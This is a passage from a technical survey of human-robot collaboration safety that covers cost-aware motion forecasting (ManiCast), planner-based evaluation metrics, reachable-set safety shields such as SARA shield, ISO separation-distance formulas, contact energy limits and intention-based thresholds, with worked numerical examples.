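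ManiCast starts from a loss that compares costs instead of positions. Let $\phi$ be the *context*, meaning the person's recent poses, $P$ the true distribution of what people do next, and $P_\theta$ the forecaster's distribution. As before, $c(\xi_R,\xi_H)$ is the cost of the robot's movement $\xi_R$ when the person makes the movement $\xi_H$. The loss is

$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi_H\sim P(\cdot\mid\phi)}\,c(\xi_R,\xi_H)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\xi_H\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid\phi)}\,c(\xi_R,\hat\xi_H)\,\Bigr|$$

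This is the gap between the true expected cost of a robot plan and its expected cost under the forecast, averaged over contexts.

This loss ignores whether a forecast error changes the robot's cost. In the stirring task, the cost at each future moment depends on whether the person is within a set distance of the pot. If so, the cost is the arm's distance from a resting position. If not, it is the arm's distance from the stirring path. Suppose the set distance is 20 centimetres. If the forecast puts a hand 50 centimetres from the pot and it ends up 70 away, the error has no effect on the cost. If the forecast puts the hand 22 centimetres away and it ends up 19 away, the error is only 3 centimetres, but it makes the arm keep stirring when it should retreat.

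The forecast and the person's actual movement have to give matching costs for every plan the robot might consider, not only the current one. If the hand will be 20 centimetres to the right of the arm and the forecast puts it 20 centimetres to the left, the current plan may cost the same in both cases. A planner looking for a detour would then move the arm right, into the hand.

Kedia and colleagues don't train on this loss directly, because training relies on knowing which small changes to the model would lower the loss. The stirring cost is flat almost everywhere, so it rarely gives that information. Moving the forecast from 70 to 60 centimetres changes nothing, and then the cost jumps at 20. Collision checks, which return yes or no, have the same problem. Even a smooth cost can make training converge slowly. Engineers also tend to adjust the cost function after the forecaster is finished,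 so the right loss may not exist yet at training time.

### More transitions and heavier wrists

Instead, ManiCast keeps the ordinary likelihood loss and changes the weights in it. For each context, Kedia and colleagues take $C_{\max}(\phi)$, the highest cost a robot movement could have in that context, and pick out the contexts where it reaches a threshold $\delta$. These are mostly *transitions*, when a person enters the robot's workspace. They then draw half of the training sample from all contexts and half from the transitions alone:

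$$Q(\phi)=0.5\,P(\phi)+0.5\,P_T(\phi)$$

If 5 per cent of the recorded contexts are transitions, they make up 52.5 per cent of the new sample ($0.5\times0.05+0.5$). Each transition then appears 10.5 times as often as before, and each ordinary context about half as often.

The other change gives each joint $j$ a weight $w_j$, so that training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi_H\sim P(\cdot\mid\phi)}\sum_{j} w_j\log P_\theta(\xi_H^{\,j}\mid\phi)$$

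The forecaster predicts seven joints of the upper body (wrists, elbows, shoulders and upper back). One version, ManiCast-W, gives each wrist a weight of 5 and every other joint a weight of 1, so the wrists account for two thirds of the total weight instead of two sevenths. Kedia and colleagues chose 5 by trial. Increasing the wrist weight reduced the error at the wrists until the weight reached about 5, where the error levelled off, but it increased the error over all joints. The version named ManiCast gives every joint a weight of 1, so its results show the effect of the sampling alone.

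### The lemma and its assumption

Lemma 1 in the ManiCast paper is the theoretical case for the new sample. It measures a forecaster's error in a context by adding up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every movement, which gives twice the total variation used earlier. Let $C_{\max}$ be the highest cost in any context and $p$ the share of contexts that are high-cost. If the error averages at most $\varepsilon$ over the original sample, then

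$$\ell(\theta)\le C_{\max}\,\varepsilon$$

and if it averages at most $\varepsilon$ over the mixed sample, then

$$\ell(\theta)\le 2\max(\delta,\;C_{\max}\,p)\,\varepsilon$$

The proof bounds the two kinds of context separately. An ordinary context appears half as often in the mixed sample as in the original, so its error is multiplied by two, but its cost can't exceed $\delta$. A high-cost context's cost can reach $C_{\max}$, but the context appears at least $1/(2p)$ times as often as in the original sample, so its contribution to the loss is at most $2p$ times its contribution to the new average.

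If the maximum cost is 1, the threshold is 0.1 and 5 per cent of contexts are high-cost, the bound for the original sample is $\varepsilon$. The bound for the mixed sample is $2\times\max(0.1,\,0.05)\,\varepsilon=0.2\,\varepsilon$, one fifth as large.

That comparison assumes that the forecaster reaches the same $\varepsilon$ on both samples, but the mixed sample is harder. A forecaster with an error of 0.1 in ordinary contexts and 0.8 in high-cost ones has an average error of 0.135 on the original sample and about 0.47 on the mixed one. The two bounds are then 0.135 and 0.094, so the second is only 30 per cent lower. Both bounds apply to the same forecaster, so even that gain comes from how the error is measured and not from better training. If all of the forecaster's errors were in high-cost contexts, the second bound would be about twice the first.

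The 5 per cent may be optimistic too. In the recordings of stirring and handovers, an episode lasts 30 to 60 seconds and contains three to five close interactions of four to five seconds each, which take up at least a fifth of the time. If they all counted as high-cost, the bound would be $0.4\,\varepsilon$ at best. It is also unclear how the threshold in the experiments relates to the lemma, because the paper calls $\delta$ a percentile and sets it to 10 per cent, but $\delta$ acts as a cost in the bound. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$, because that would require knowing every movement a person might make after a given context, and each context occurs only once in the recordings. The lemma explains why the sampling is sensible, but an engineer can't use it to certify a robot.

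### The kitchen experiments

The recordings are the first version of CoMaD, the Collaborative Manipulation Dataset. The same two people appear throughout, stirring a pot and adding vegetables (19 episodes), handing objects to each other (27) and setting a table (15). Kedia and colleagues trained a graph network on AMASS, the large archive of general movement, and then fine-tuned it on CoMaD for five minutes.

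The planner used *model predictive control*. Fifty times a second, it sampled many possible movements of the seven-joint arm, scored each under the forecast, and carried out the first step of the best-scoring one. In the measured tests the arm was real, but the person was a recording from CoMaD and so couldn't react to it. The tests covered 9 entries into the pot and 10 handovers.

| Forecast given to the planner | Arm stops earlier by (ms) | False detections | Right handover place | Finds the place earlier by (ms) |
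|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pose | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Constant velocity | 368 ± 51 | 67% | 20% | 246 ± 146 |
| Trained on AMASS only | −139 ± 19 | 11% | 90% | −127 ± 17 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 203 ± 22 | 0% | 100% | 189 ± 48 |
| ManiCast | 247 ± 26 | 0% | 100% | 450 ± 125 |
| ManiCast, transitions only | 271 ± 26 | 11% | 100% | 473 ± 124 |
| ManiCast-W, heavier wrists | 290 ± 30 | 11% | 100% | 488 ± 133 |
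| Arm's-length spheres | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | none |
| The recorded future | 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 1,000 |

*Times are relative to planning with the person's current pose, with standard errors. From Kedia and colleagues.*

Constant velocity made the arm stop earlier than any other realistic forecast did, but it also falsely predicted six entries and got the handover place right only two times in ten. The forecaster trained on AMASS alone was worse than no forecast because its predictions lagged behind the person's actual position.

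Most of ManiCast's gain in stopping time comes from fine-tuning on kitchen recordings, which would be possible with any forecaster. The new sampling adds another 43 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels about 4 centimetres. If the two results were independent, this difference would be 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance, although comparing the results entry by entry might be more precise. The gain in finding the handover place is larger, at 261 milliseconds, or about twice its standard error. Even so, the arm took 3.96 seconds to reach the object, compared with 3.87 after ordinary fine-tuning, though its path was shorter.

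The false detection rates in the table are each based on nine events, so the 0 per cent for ManiCast and the 11 per cent for ManiCast-W differ by one event. Zero in nine is consistent with a true rate of up to about 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so these results don't show that one is more reliable.

The forecast errors show the same pattern as the stopping times. In the stirring task, the usual score, average error over all moments, was nearly the same for ManiCast (45.1 millimetres) and ordinary fine-tuning (44.8). During transitions, ManiCast's average error was lower, at 58.4 millimetres against 63.3. The improvement is modest. When forecasting one second ahead during transitions, ManiCast still misplaced the wrists by 16.9 centimetres on average, against 18.0 for ordinary fine-tuning.

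Kedia and colleagues also tested a "worst case" forecast, which treats everything within one arm's length of each shoulder as occupied. Anyone close enough to use the pot can reach it, so the robot's arm stayed retracted throughout the stirring task. In the handover task, it never approached the person's hand.

This is weak evidence against worst-case methods in general. The spheres ignore time, as if the hand could already be anywhere within reach. A region that grows from the hand's current position at 2 metres per second would be much smaller at first, and as large as the spheres by the end of the planner's one-second horizon. The handover result is even weaker evidence, because that planner needs a single predicted wrist position to aim for and a sphere doesn't supply one.

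### Later work on the same data

The same laboratory also used half-and-half sampling in *MOSAIC*, the cooking system whose collision results came up earlier. It replaced the motion-capture suit with a depth camera and added random errors to the training input, because camera measurements are noisier. When a live person reached into the pot, the arm took 135 milliseconds to react using the current pose, 65 using a forecaster trained as in ManiCast, and 49 using the one trained with noise. In handovers, the version trained without noise was slower than following the hand, at 1.67 seconds compared with 1.54, and its erratic forecasts made the arm jerk. Each condition had ten trials, and the only two collisions happened with the current pose. If the choice of forecast made no difference, both would still fall in that group about one time in ten.

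A cost-aware forecast may still be wrong if the person reacts to the robot, because the loss above uses the same distribution of the person's movement whatever the robot plans to do. *InteRACT* (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) adds the robot's planned position one second ahead as an input. If a can and a pepper are on a shelf, a forecaster without this input may give the person an equal chance of reaching for either one, so that neither looks safe for the robot. If the input shows the robot reaching for the can, the forecaster can predict that the person will take the pepper.

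To train it, they extended CoMaD to 270 episodes with eight people working in pairs, and added 217 episodes in which a person worked beside an arm that another person controlled remotely. The new input lowered the forecast error one second ahead on every task. But the training loss was again plain position error, and they left tests with a planner for later.

CoMaD has since been used more widely than the cost-aware loss. Liu and colleagues use it to compare their forecaster with eight existing ones, scoring all nine by MPJPE. They mention cost-aware forecasting only as related work, and object that such systems typically don't model the person's and the robot's movements together.

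### Scoring forecasts by the plans they produce

The same reasoning can change how researchers evaluate a forecaster, even one they trained in the ordinary way. They run the planner on the forecast and on what actually happened, and then compare the results. This kind of score comes from self-driving cars. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced *planning KL-divergence* (PKL) to score systems that detect objects on the road. It trains a planner on recorded driving to output a probability for each future position $x$ of the car. For the true objects $o^{*}$ and the detected objects $\hat o$, the score is

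$$\mathrm{PKL}=\sum_{0<\Delta<T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^{*})\,\big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat o)\bigr)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same formula works for a robot arm with forecasts in place of detections. If the planner slows the arm with a probability of 0.9 given the worker's real reach, and of 0.1 given a forecast that misses it, the divergence for that moment is 1.76. An equally large miss on the far side of the worker's body would leave the plan alone and score 0.

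This score doesn't work for a planner that always picks the single movement that best meets its objective, because the divergence is then either zero or infinite. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids the score for that reason. It weighted errors by their consequences when training forecasters before ManiCast did, though for traffic, and tested the effect on driving in a simulator.

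PKL can also miss errors that matter. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a case in which a detector reported objects that weren't there. The car's plan barely changed, so PKL was close to zero (−0.25), but the planner's costs changed much more, and a score based on those costs was −61.7. For a robot arm, such an error could change the plan when two options have nearly equal costs. In principle, ManiCast's loss can catch these errors because it penalizes getting the cost of any plan wrong.

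The broader family of methods is called *decision-focused learning*, which trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions that follow from it. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) notes that small errors near a decision boundary can flip the chosen action, as with the 3-centimetre miss at the pot. The main obstacle to such training is that the optimiser must solve its problem again at every step. The paper's method solves the problem once and then, for many steps, reuses its *dual variables*, which measure how strongly each constraint affects the quantity being minimised.

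Planner-based scores depend on the planner, so a forecaster that ranks best with a cautious planner may not rank best with a bold one. Many of these scores also judge each forecast separately. *Closing the Loop* (2025) criticises driving benchmarks for requiring one prediction per scene, because this hides forecasts that jump from one moment to the next. An arm that replans 50 times a second would follow those jumps, as the jerky handovers in *MOSAIC* show. If the person's movements are recorded, the score also leaves out how people respond to a real robot. Stratton and colleagues list unfamiliar situations and the novelty of the robot among the things that tests on recordings miss.

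### No bound, and no help with missing movements

Cost-aware training lowers the loss $\ell$, which is an average over contexts, so a forecaster with a low loss can still be badly wrong in one of them. ManiCast gives the planner one predicted course of movement, without a region around it or a probability that the person will stay inside that region, so an engineer can't tell from the forecast how far the arm must stay from the cook.

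The forecaster also may not learn to predict dangerous movements that the cost function leaves out. In the stirring task, the only part of the cost that depends on the person is whether they are near the pot. A hand that approaches the robot arm's elbow from the side adds nothing to the cost, so training doesn't reward predicting it well. The table-setting task includes a cost for collisions between the person and the arm.

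Reweighting can't add movements that nobody recorded, such as a grab at a falling knife. Giving transitions 10.5 times their former weight also makes the forecaster depend more on the few in the data, which in the first version of CoMaD came from two people. Fine-tuning made forecasts less accurate outside the kitchen. The average error on AMASS rose from 63 to 99 millimetres after ordinary fine-tuning and to 103.5 with ManiCast. Some transitions may be hard to predict even when the data include similar ones, because many began with a spoken request or a slight facial gesture, and the forecaster receives only joint positions.

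Kedia and colleagues list having only two subjects as a limitation and warn that the forecaster may fail for people who move differently. The *InteRACT* paper recommends separate safety mechanisms, since a forecast error could lead to a collision.

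## Planning for every movement a body could make

A robot can avoid a worker without predicting what the worker is likely to do. Given a hand's position and top speed, software can calculate everywhere the hand could be by the time the robot arm stops, and keep the arm out of that region. Even a sudden lunge stays within the region, as long as the hand doesn't exceed the assumed top speed. The arm's-length spheres that Kedia and colleagues tried in the kitchen are a crude version of this idea.

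### The reachable set of a wrist

The *reachable set* of a body part contains every position it could occupy at a given time under stated limits on its movement. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, define it for any system whose state changes according to $\dot x=f(x,u,w)$, where $u$ is an input and $w$ a disturbance:

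$$\mathcal{X}^{e}(t)=\{\chi(t;x_0,u,w)\;:\;x_0\in\mathcal{X}_0,\;u(\tau)\in\mathcal{U},\;w(\tau)\in\mathcal{W}\ \text{for all }\tau\le t\}$$

Here $\chi$ is the state the system reaches at time $t$ from the start $x_0$, and the three sets hold all the starts, inputs and disturbances that the designer considers possible. For a wrist, the state can simply be its position and the input its velocity, with a top speed $v_{\max}$. Suppose a camera puts the wrist at $\hat p$ with an error of at most $\delta$, and the planner uses this measurement after a delay $\Delta$. The reachable set is then a sphere:

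$$\mathcal{R}(t)=\{p:\lVert p-\hat p\rVert\le \delta+v_{\max}(\Delta+t)\}$$

When the camera took the image, the wrist was within $\delta$ of the measured point. Since then it has travelled at most $v_{\max}(\Delta+t)$, so it is now within $\delta + v_{\max}(\Delta+t)$ of that point.

If a person's wrist is limited to 2.0 metres per second and the robot arm needs 0.4 seconds to stop, a little longer than the arm at the bench, the wrist could reach any point within 0.8 metres before the robot stops. Before any measurement error or delay is added, that sphere has a volume of about 2.1 cubic metres, roughly the size of a large wardrobe. The volume grows with the cube of the radius, so small delays add a lot to it. With a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, it would be only 0.9 cubic metres. If the camera can be wrong by 5 centimetres and the image is 66 milliseconds old, as in the camera system described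 earlier, the radius rises to 98 centimetres and the volume to almost 4 cubic metres.

A real wrist can't cover that whole sphere because it needs time to speed up and is attached to a shoulder. For most systems nobody can compute the exact reachable set, so researchers compute a larger one that certainly contains it. This can slow the robot down, but a set that is too small could let it hit somebody.

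For a whole forearm, the software uses a *capsule*, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. It contains every point within a radius $r$ of the line between the measured positions of the elbow and wrist. If the true elbow and wrist are each within 80 centimetres of those positions, every point on the line between them is within 80 centimetres of the measured line. Adding 5 centimetres for the thickness of the arm gives $r=0.85$ metres. For a forearm 25 centimetres long, the capsule's volume is about 3.1 cubic metres.

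### The same reasoning in industrial standards

Safety engineers used this reasoning before anybody put it into a robot's planner, but they reduce the region to one distance. The relevant standard is ISO 13855, on where to place safety devices around machines. In its current edition, ISO (2024), the International Organization for Standardization, defines the *separation distance* $S$ as the smallest distance between a protective device and the hazard that keeps a person from reaching the hazard before the dangerous movement ends. It is the sum of the distances a person can cover in that time:

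$$S=K\,T+D_{DS}+Z$$

$K$ is the approach speed and $T$ the time from the moment the device triggers until the machine is safe. $D_{DS}$ is how far a body part can get past the device before it triggers, for example when fingers slip between two beams of a light curtain. $Z$ covers supplements such as measurement tolerance.

Suppose a light curtain reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.4, and fingers can get 10 centimetres past the beams. For a person approaching at 2.0 metres per second, the curtain must stand 2.0 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 metres outside the arm's reach. If the arm reaches 0.9 metres, it stops whenever anyone comes within 2 metres of its base, even if the arm is on the far side and moving away.

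*Speed and separation monitoring* replaces the fixed boundary with a distance that changes as the robot and the person move. The robot must slow or stop when the actual gap falls below

$$S_p=v_h(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

- $v_h(T_r+T_s)$ is how far the person can move while the system reacts ($T_r$) and the arm brakes ($T_s$).
- $v_rT_r$ is how far the arm moves towards the person, at speed $v_r$, before the brakes act.
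- $S_s$ is the distance the arm covers while braking.
- $C$ is the distance a body part can intrude before the sensors register it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second and brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.4 seconds, travelling 20 centimetres as it brakes. The reaction time is 0.1 seconds, the two position errors are 5 centimetres and 1 centimetre, and $C$ is zero because the cameras track the hand itself. At a hand speed of 2.0 metres per second, the required distance is 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.36 metres. The worker's possible movement accounts for 1.0 metre of this, almost three quarters.

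Slowing the arm helps mainly because it can then stop sooner. At half a metre per second with the same brakes, the required distance is 76 centimetres. If the hand is 50 centimetres away, the arm may still move towards it at about 25 centimetres per second, but it has to be stationary when the hand is 26 centimetres away. This limit roughly matches the 20 centimetres that Thumm and colleagues give as the distance at which this kind of monitoring can still keep an arm running.

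ISO published the current editions of two robot standards in February 2025: the third edition of ISO 10218-1, on the robot itself (ISO, 2025), and the second edition of ISO 10218-2, on robot installations (ISO, 2025). ISO 13855:2024 replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. It calls the changing distance the *dynamic separation distance* and the safety function that maintains it *speed and separation control*. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification on collaborative robots (ISO, 2016), is still current, although ISO marked it for revision in June 2025. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, reports that its content has already moved into ISO 10218-2 and lists three forms of collaboration there: guiding the robot by hand, speed and separation monitoring, and limiting the robot's power and force. The research described below cites older texts, including the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 and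 a final draft of ISO 10218-2.

### How SARA shield checks a movement

The separation formula treats the person as if they were always heading straight for the robot, and it uses only one distance. A robot knows more than that, because it has planned its own path. SARA shield, the safety check in the camera system described earlier, uses the whole path and every limb. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built the original for an arm whose planner was a neural network trained by trial and error. Nobody can guarantee what such a network will do, so the shield checks each movement before the arm makes it. The network might pick a new target five times a second, while the shield runs 250 times a second. Each cycle goes as follows:

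1. The shield computes a smooth movement towards the latest target. This is the *intended* movement.
2. It takes one control step of this movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a standstill. The arm brakes as hard as its manufacturer allows but stays on the same path.
3. It divides the time until the standstill into short intervals. For each interval, it encloses every robot link in a capsule that covers the link's movement, and every body part in a capsule that covers its reachable set.
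4. It checks every robot capsule against every human capsule from the same interval.
5. If no pair overlaps, the arm carries out the intended step. If any pair does, the arm follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed.

Capsules make the fourth step fast because two capsules overlap exactly when the shortest distance between their centre lines is no more than the sum of their radii. Suppose a robot arm brakes while moving away from a worker's hand. Its centre line is 75 centimetres from the hand when braking starts and 95 centimetres away when it stops 0.4 seconds later. The robot link has a radius of 8 centimetres, the worker's arm has a radius of 5 centimetres, and the hand can move 80 centimetres in that time. At the end, the radii, including the hand's possible movement, add up to 93 centimetres, which is less than 95, so the movement passes. A check that compared the whole movement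 with the final reachable set would reject it, because 75 is less than 93. In the newer version of the shield, the full check took 0.41 milliseconds on average, and the real robot arm's control cycle was 6 milliseconds.

The proof that the arm is always safe shows by induction that, at every control step, the arm has a checked braking manoeuvre starting from its present state.

The claim holds at the beginning because the arm is standing still, and staying still is such a manoeuvre. Suppose it holds at some step. If the new movement passes the check, the arm takes one intended step and arrives at the start of the new braking manoeuvre, which the shield has just checked. If it fails, the arm continues the old manoeuvre, and the rest of that manoeuvre is a checked way to stop from wherever the arm then is. The claim therefore holds at the next step too, and so at every step.

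A check remains valid if the worker suddenly changes direction, because the reachable set already includes everywhere the worker's hand could go before the arm stops. If a check fails but the hand then withdraws, a new movement passes within a few milliseconds, and the arm can speed up again without first coming to a full stop.

### What the proof assumes

The induction seems sound, but whether it protects the worker depends on four premises: people move no faster than an assumed limit, sensing errors stay within a known bound, the arm stays within a known distance of its planned path, and a stopped arm counts as safe.

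The speed limit is the weakest of these. Thumm and Althoff use 2.0 metres per second, and the later version of the shield uses 1.6. Both figures come from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which gives 2.0 for hand movements and 1.6 for walking. After 0.4 seconds, the sphere at 1.6 metres per second has about half the volume of the sphere at 2.0. A hand is the body part most likely to meet the arm, so the higher value seems better for it.

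People can move faster than ISO's approach speeds. ISO describes these speeds as proven in practice, but they leave out running, jumping and falling. Anything in free fall passes the limit of 2 metres per second after about 20 centimetres, so a worker who trips or lunges after a dropped screwdriver can easily exceed it. Recordings of everyday activities also suggest that people exceed it. When Thumm and colleagues used the Human3.6M recordings to compare their camera-based regions with those from the speed limit, they removed every test movement faster than 2.0 metres per second. The paper gives no count of the movements removed.

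A hand that exceeds the speed limit can still stay inside the sphere, because the sphere depends on the distance covered over the whole interval. A hand that speeds up evenly from rest to 3 metres per second over 0.4 seconds travels only 60 centimetres and stays inside. A hand that moves at 3 metres per second throughout travels 1.2 metres and ends up 40 centimetres outside. A designer could raise the limit to 4 metres per second, but the volume would be eight times as large and the robot's arm would hardly move.

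**The bound on sensing errors** is easier to meet with motion capture than with ordinary cameras. The original shield needs every joint position to within a known error, and its designers suggest using motion capture. On a factory floor, the robot's arm may hide the worker's elbow from a camera, and a network that estimates poses can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar image. If the shield allows for 5 centimetres of error and the estimate is off by 20, the hand can be up to 15 centimetres outside the sphere meant to contain it. The camera system of Thumm and colleagues also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so it computes no reachable set for a colleague who leans in to help. They leave the case of people entering or exiting the workspace to future work.

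The bound on the arm's own movement is the least doubtful, because engineers can measure a machine repeatedly. The 2022 version assumed that the arm follows its planned path exactly, and the later one adds an allowance for tracking error to each robot capsule. That allowance is valid only for the arm as the engineers modelled it. If a heavier part in the gripper lengthens braking from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, a person's hand can travel 20 centimetres farther than the check covered.

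The rule that a stopped arm is safe follows the standards, and it mostly makes sense at a bench. A worker can still walk into a stationary arm, and the result depends on what the arm is holding. A blunt gripper may cause a bruise, but a blade or a hot pan could cause a worse injury. The rule fits less well for a legged robot, which may fall if it freezes mid-step. Thumm and colleagues name humanoid robots as future work for the shield.

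### The objection that the robot hardly moves

Planning for every possible movement can leave the robot stopped or slow for most of the day. Researchers who study robots that drive through crowds call this the freezing robot problem. If every pedestrian might step anywhere, every path looks blocked. At a shared bench, a worker's hands are within 80 centimetres of the arm most of the time, so a sphere of that radius around each hand leaves the arm little room to move.

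Thumm and colleagues measured how much work a robot arm loses when it uses a safety method. They recorded six people doing five three-minute tasks, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling parts, in the workspace of a robot that stood still. They then simulated an arm moving between two points on the table among the recorded people. For each of several safety methods, they counted how much of its movement the arm completed compared with an arm without any safety method.

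| Safety method | Movement completed | Proof for moving people and sharp tools |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8 ± 10.7% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 ± 8.5% | No |
| Reachable sets, stop at the last possible moment | 59.2 ± 19.7% | Yes |
| Full speed, but 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5 ± 13.8% | No |
| Speed set by the arm's effective mass, person assumed still | 83.4 ± 3.4% | No |
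| SARA shield with contact, every contact treated as trapping | 82.3 ± 13.1% | Yes |
| SARA shield with contact, free and trapping contacts separated | 92.6 ± 6.3% | Yes |

*Mean and standard deviation over 30 trials with a blunt gripper, from Thumm and colleagues.*

The objection holds for fixed zones, where the arm did almost nothing. Reachable sets without contact did much better, but the arm still lost about 40 per cent of its movement, and the large standard deviation means it lost far more in some trials. A test with a real arm gave a similar figure, 55.9 per cent. These results assume a limit of 1.6 metres per second, and a limit of 2.0 would lower them. People who see a moving arm might keep out of its way more than the recorded people did, but the real-arm result suggests this effect is small, at least for users who work with the arm for a few minutes.

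A planner can shrink the region, for example by ruling out movements that fit none of the worker's plausible goals, or by accepting a small, stated probability that the hand leaves the region. The last two rows of the table come from a different approach, which keeps the full reachable set and changes what the robot arm may do inside it.

### Letting contact happen below pain and injury limits

Touching somebody does no harm if the arm is slow enough, so the shield needs to prevent only contacts that could hurt. An early version of this approach, in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots, slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact. The arm is almost stopped at that speed, but the robot can still hand somebody an object.

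The newer version, which the journal *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* accepted in 2026, limits the arm's kinetic energy according to what it might hit. Thumm and colleagues separate two kinds of contact. In a *constrained* contact, the arm traps a body part against the table, a wall or another part of the robot. In an *unconstrained* contact, the body part can give way. They cite recent experiments in which the safe forces for unconstrained contacts were up to 20 times higher. A movement now passes the check if, for every robot link, every body part and every interval, one of these conditions holds:

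- the capsules do not overlap
- contact is possible but trapping is not, and the link's energy is below the injury limit for a free body part
- trapping is possible, and the link's energy is below the lower limit for pain and injury to a trapped body part.

The shield uses the same kind of geometry to rule out trapping. A hand can't be trapped against the table if its reachable set doesn't touch the table, if the gap between arm and table is wider than the hand, or if every point of the link is moving away from the table. The shield takes the hand's width from 95th-percentile body measurements, and someone has to tell the system if a larger person works there. If both of a worker's hands could be under the arm together, the shield adds their widths.

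| Body part | Blunt surface | Edge, body part trapped | Edge, body part free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

*Highest permitted contact energy in joules, from Thumm and colleagues. The blunt limits are the same for trapped and free body parts.*

At the point of contact in one experiment, the robot arm acted like a mass of about 4.3 kilograms. By $E=\tfrac12mv^2$, a gripper with an edge may then touch a free hand at about 42 centimetres per second, but a trapped hand at only 10. At 25 centimetres per second, the reduced speed in the standard's draft, the arm would have more than six times the energy allowed for contact with a trapped hand.

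For a blunt gripper, separating the two kinds of contact raised the completed movement from 82.3 to 92.6 per cent, which is hard to explain. The limits for blunt contact are the same whether or not the arm can trap the hand, so the distinction should make no difference. Some other setting in the simulation must have differed, or one of the tables contains a mistake. The improvement over stopping before contact, from 59 to more than 80 per cent, doesn't depend on this unexplained gain.

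Thumm and colleagues also checked the contact energies on a real arm. For trapping contacts, they pressed the arm against a certified measuring device, five times for each combination of four gripper shapes and five body parts, and no force exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so these 100 measurements test the arm's speed control but not the cameras or tracking. For free contacts, the arm struck a pendulum, and they calculated the energy it received from the height of its swing. All the values were below the limits. This evidence is weaker, because a pendulum can receive less energy than the arm had, and at higher speeds it received much less than expected. The researchers suspect they were wrong to assume a perfectly elastic collision.

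The limits are uncertain too. The limits for sharp tools come from experiments on substitutes for human tissue, and for contacts where the body part is free to move, Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like animal dewclaws. They note that results on pain vary widely between studies even for blunt contacts. The limit for a free body part is based on injury, so a contact within that limit may still hurt. The shield limits only the initial blow. If the arm keeps pressing on a trapped hand, a separate reaction has to release it, which took up to 100 milliseconds in Thumm and colleagues' system.

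This version adds the premise that matters most for sudden movements. Thumm and colleagues assume, as most work on contact limits does, that the person does not actively move into a hurtful contact, so the two never approach each other faster than the robot is moving. Yet the reachable set in the same check allows the hand to move at 1.6 metres per second in any direction. If an edge on the gripper is moving at the permitted 42 centimetres per second and a worker, grabbing at a falling screwdriver, drives a hand into it at 1.6 metres per second, they meet at about 2 metres per second. Because energy grows with the square of the speed, the collision has roughly 23 times the energy the check allowed for. If the arm had stopped, the hand would still hit it at 1.6 metres per second, with about 14 times the allowed energy.

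## Planning for every movement a model of intention leaves open

A reachable set based only on a speed limit includes movements that make no sense for the task, such as a hand shooting backwards halfway through turning a screw. A robot that can estimate what the person is trying to do can leave out the least plausible movements and stop less often. Andrea Bajcsy, Somil Bansal, Ellis Ratner, Claire Tomlin and Anca Dragan developed a method for this, and Bajcsy (2022) describes it in full in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*. The method starts from a model that gives probabilities to a person's next actions. It uses these probabilities only to rule out very unlikely actions and treats all the others as possible.

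### Five things a hand might do next

Suppose the worker at the bench is driving a screw and a model gives these probabilities to the hand's next action:

| Next action | Probability | Most likely forecast | Threshold of 0.05 | Full worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep driving the screw | 0.55 | kept | kept | kept |
| Reach for the screw box | 0.30 | – | kept | kept |
| Reach for the drill | 0.10 | – | kept | kept |
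| Wave to a colleague | 0.04 | – | – | kept |
| Lunge after a falling part | 0.01 | – | – | kept |

A planner that plans only for the most likely movement may send the arm past the screw box, although the worker reaches for the box three times in ten. Full worst-case planning must always keep the arm out of the way of a lunge. With the threshold, the arm avoids the paths to the screw box and the drill but can use space that only a wave or a lunge would reach.

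The exact probabilities of the kept actions do not affect the plan. It would be the same if the true probabilities of the first three were 0.30, 0.50 and 0.15. This is the method's main advantage, because a model of someone's intentions is more likely to be right about which actions are very unlikely than about whether a reach has a probability of 0.3 or 0.5.

### From the threshold to a region

Bajcsy's main example is a person who walks at 0.6 metres per second towards one of two goals. For each goal, the model gives every heading a probability from a bell curve centred on the direction of that goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The robot doesn't know which goal is the right one, so it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each goal, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the person move. At position $x$, with belief $b(\theta)$ in each goal $\theta$, the probability of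 action $u$ is the average over goals, and the allowed actions are those that reach the threshold $\delta$:

$$p(u\mid z)=\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\,p(u\mid x,\theta),\qquad \mathcal U(z)=\{u: p(u\mid z)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $z$ is the position and the belief together. The state must include the belief because a person's second step is usually consistent with the first. Applying the current belief to every future step would amount to assuming that the person picks a new goal at each one.

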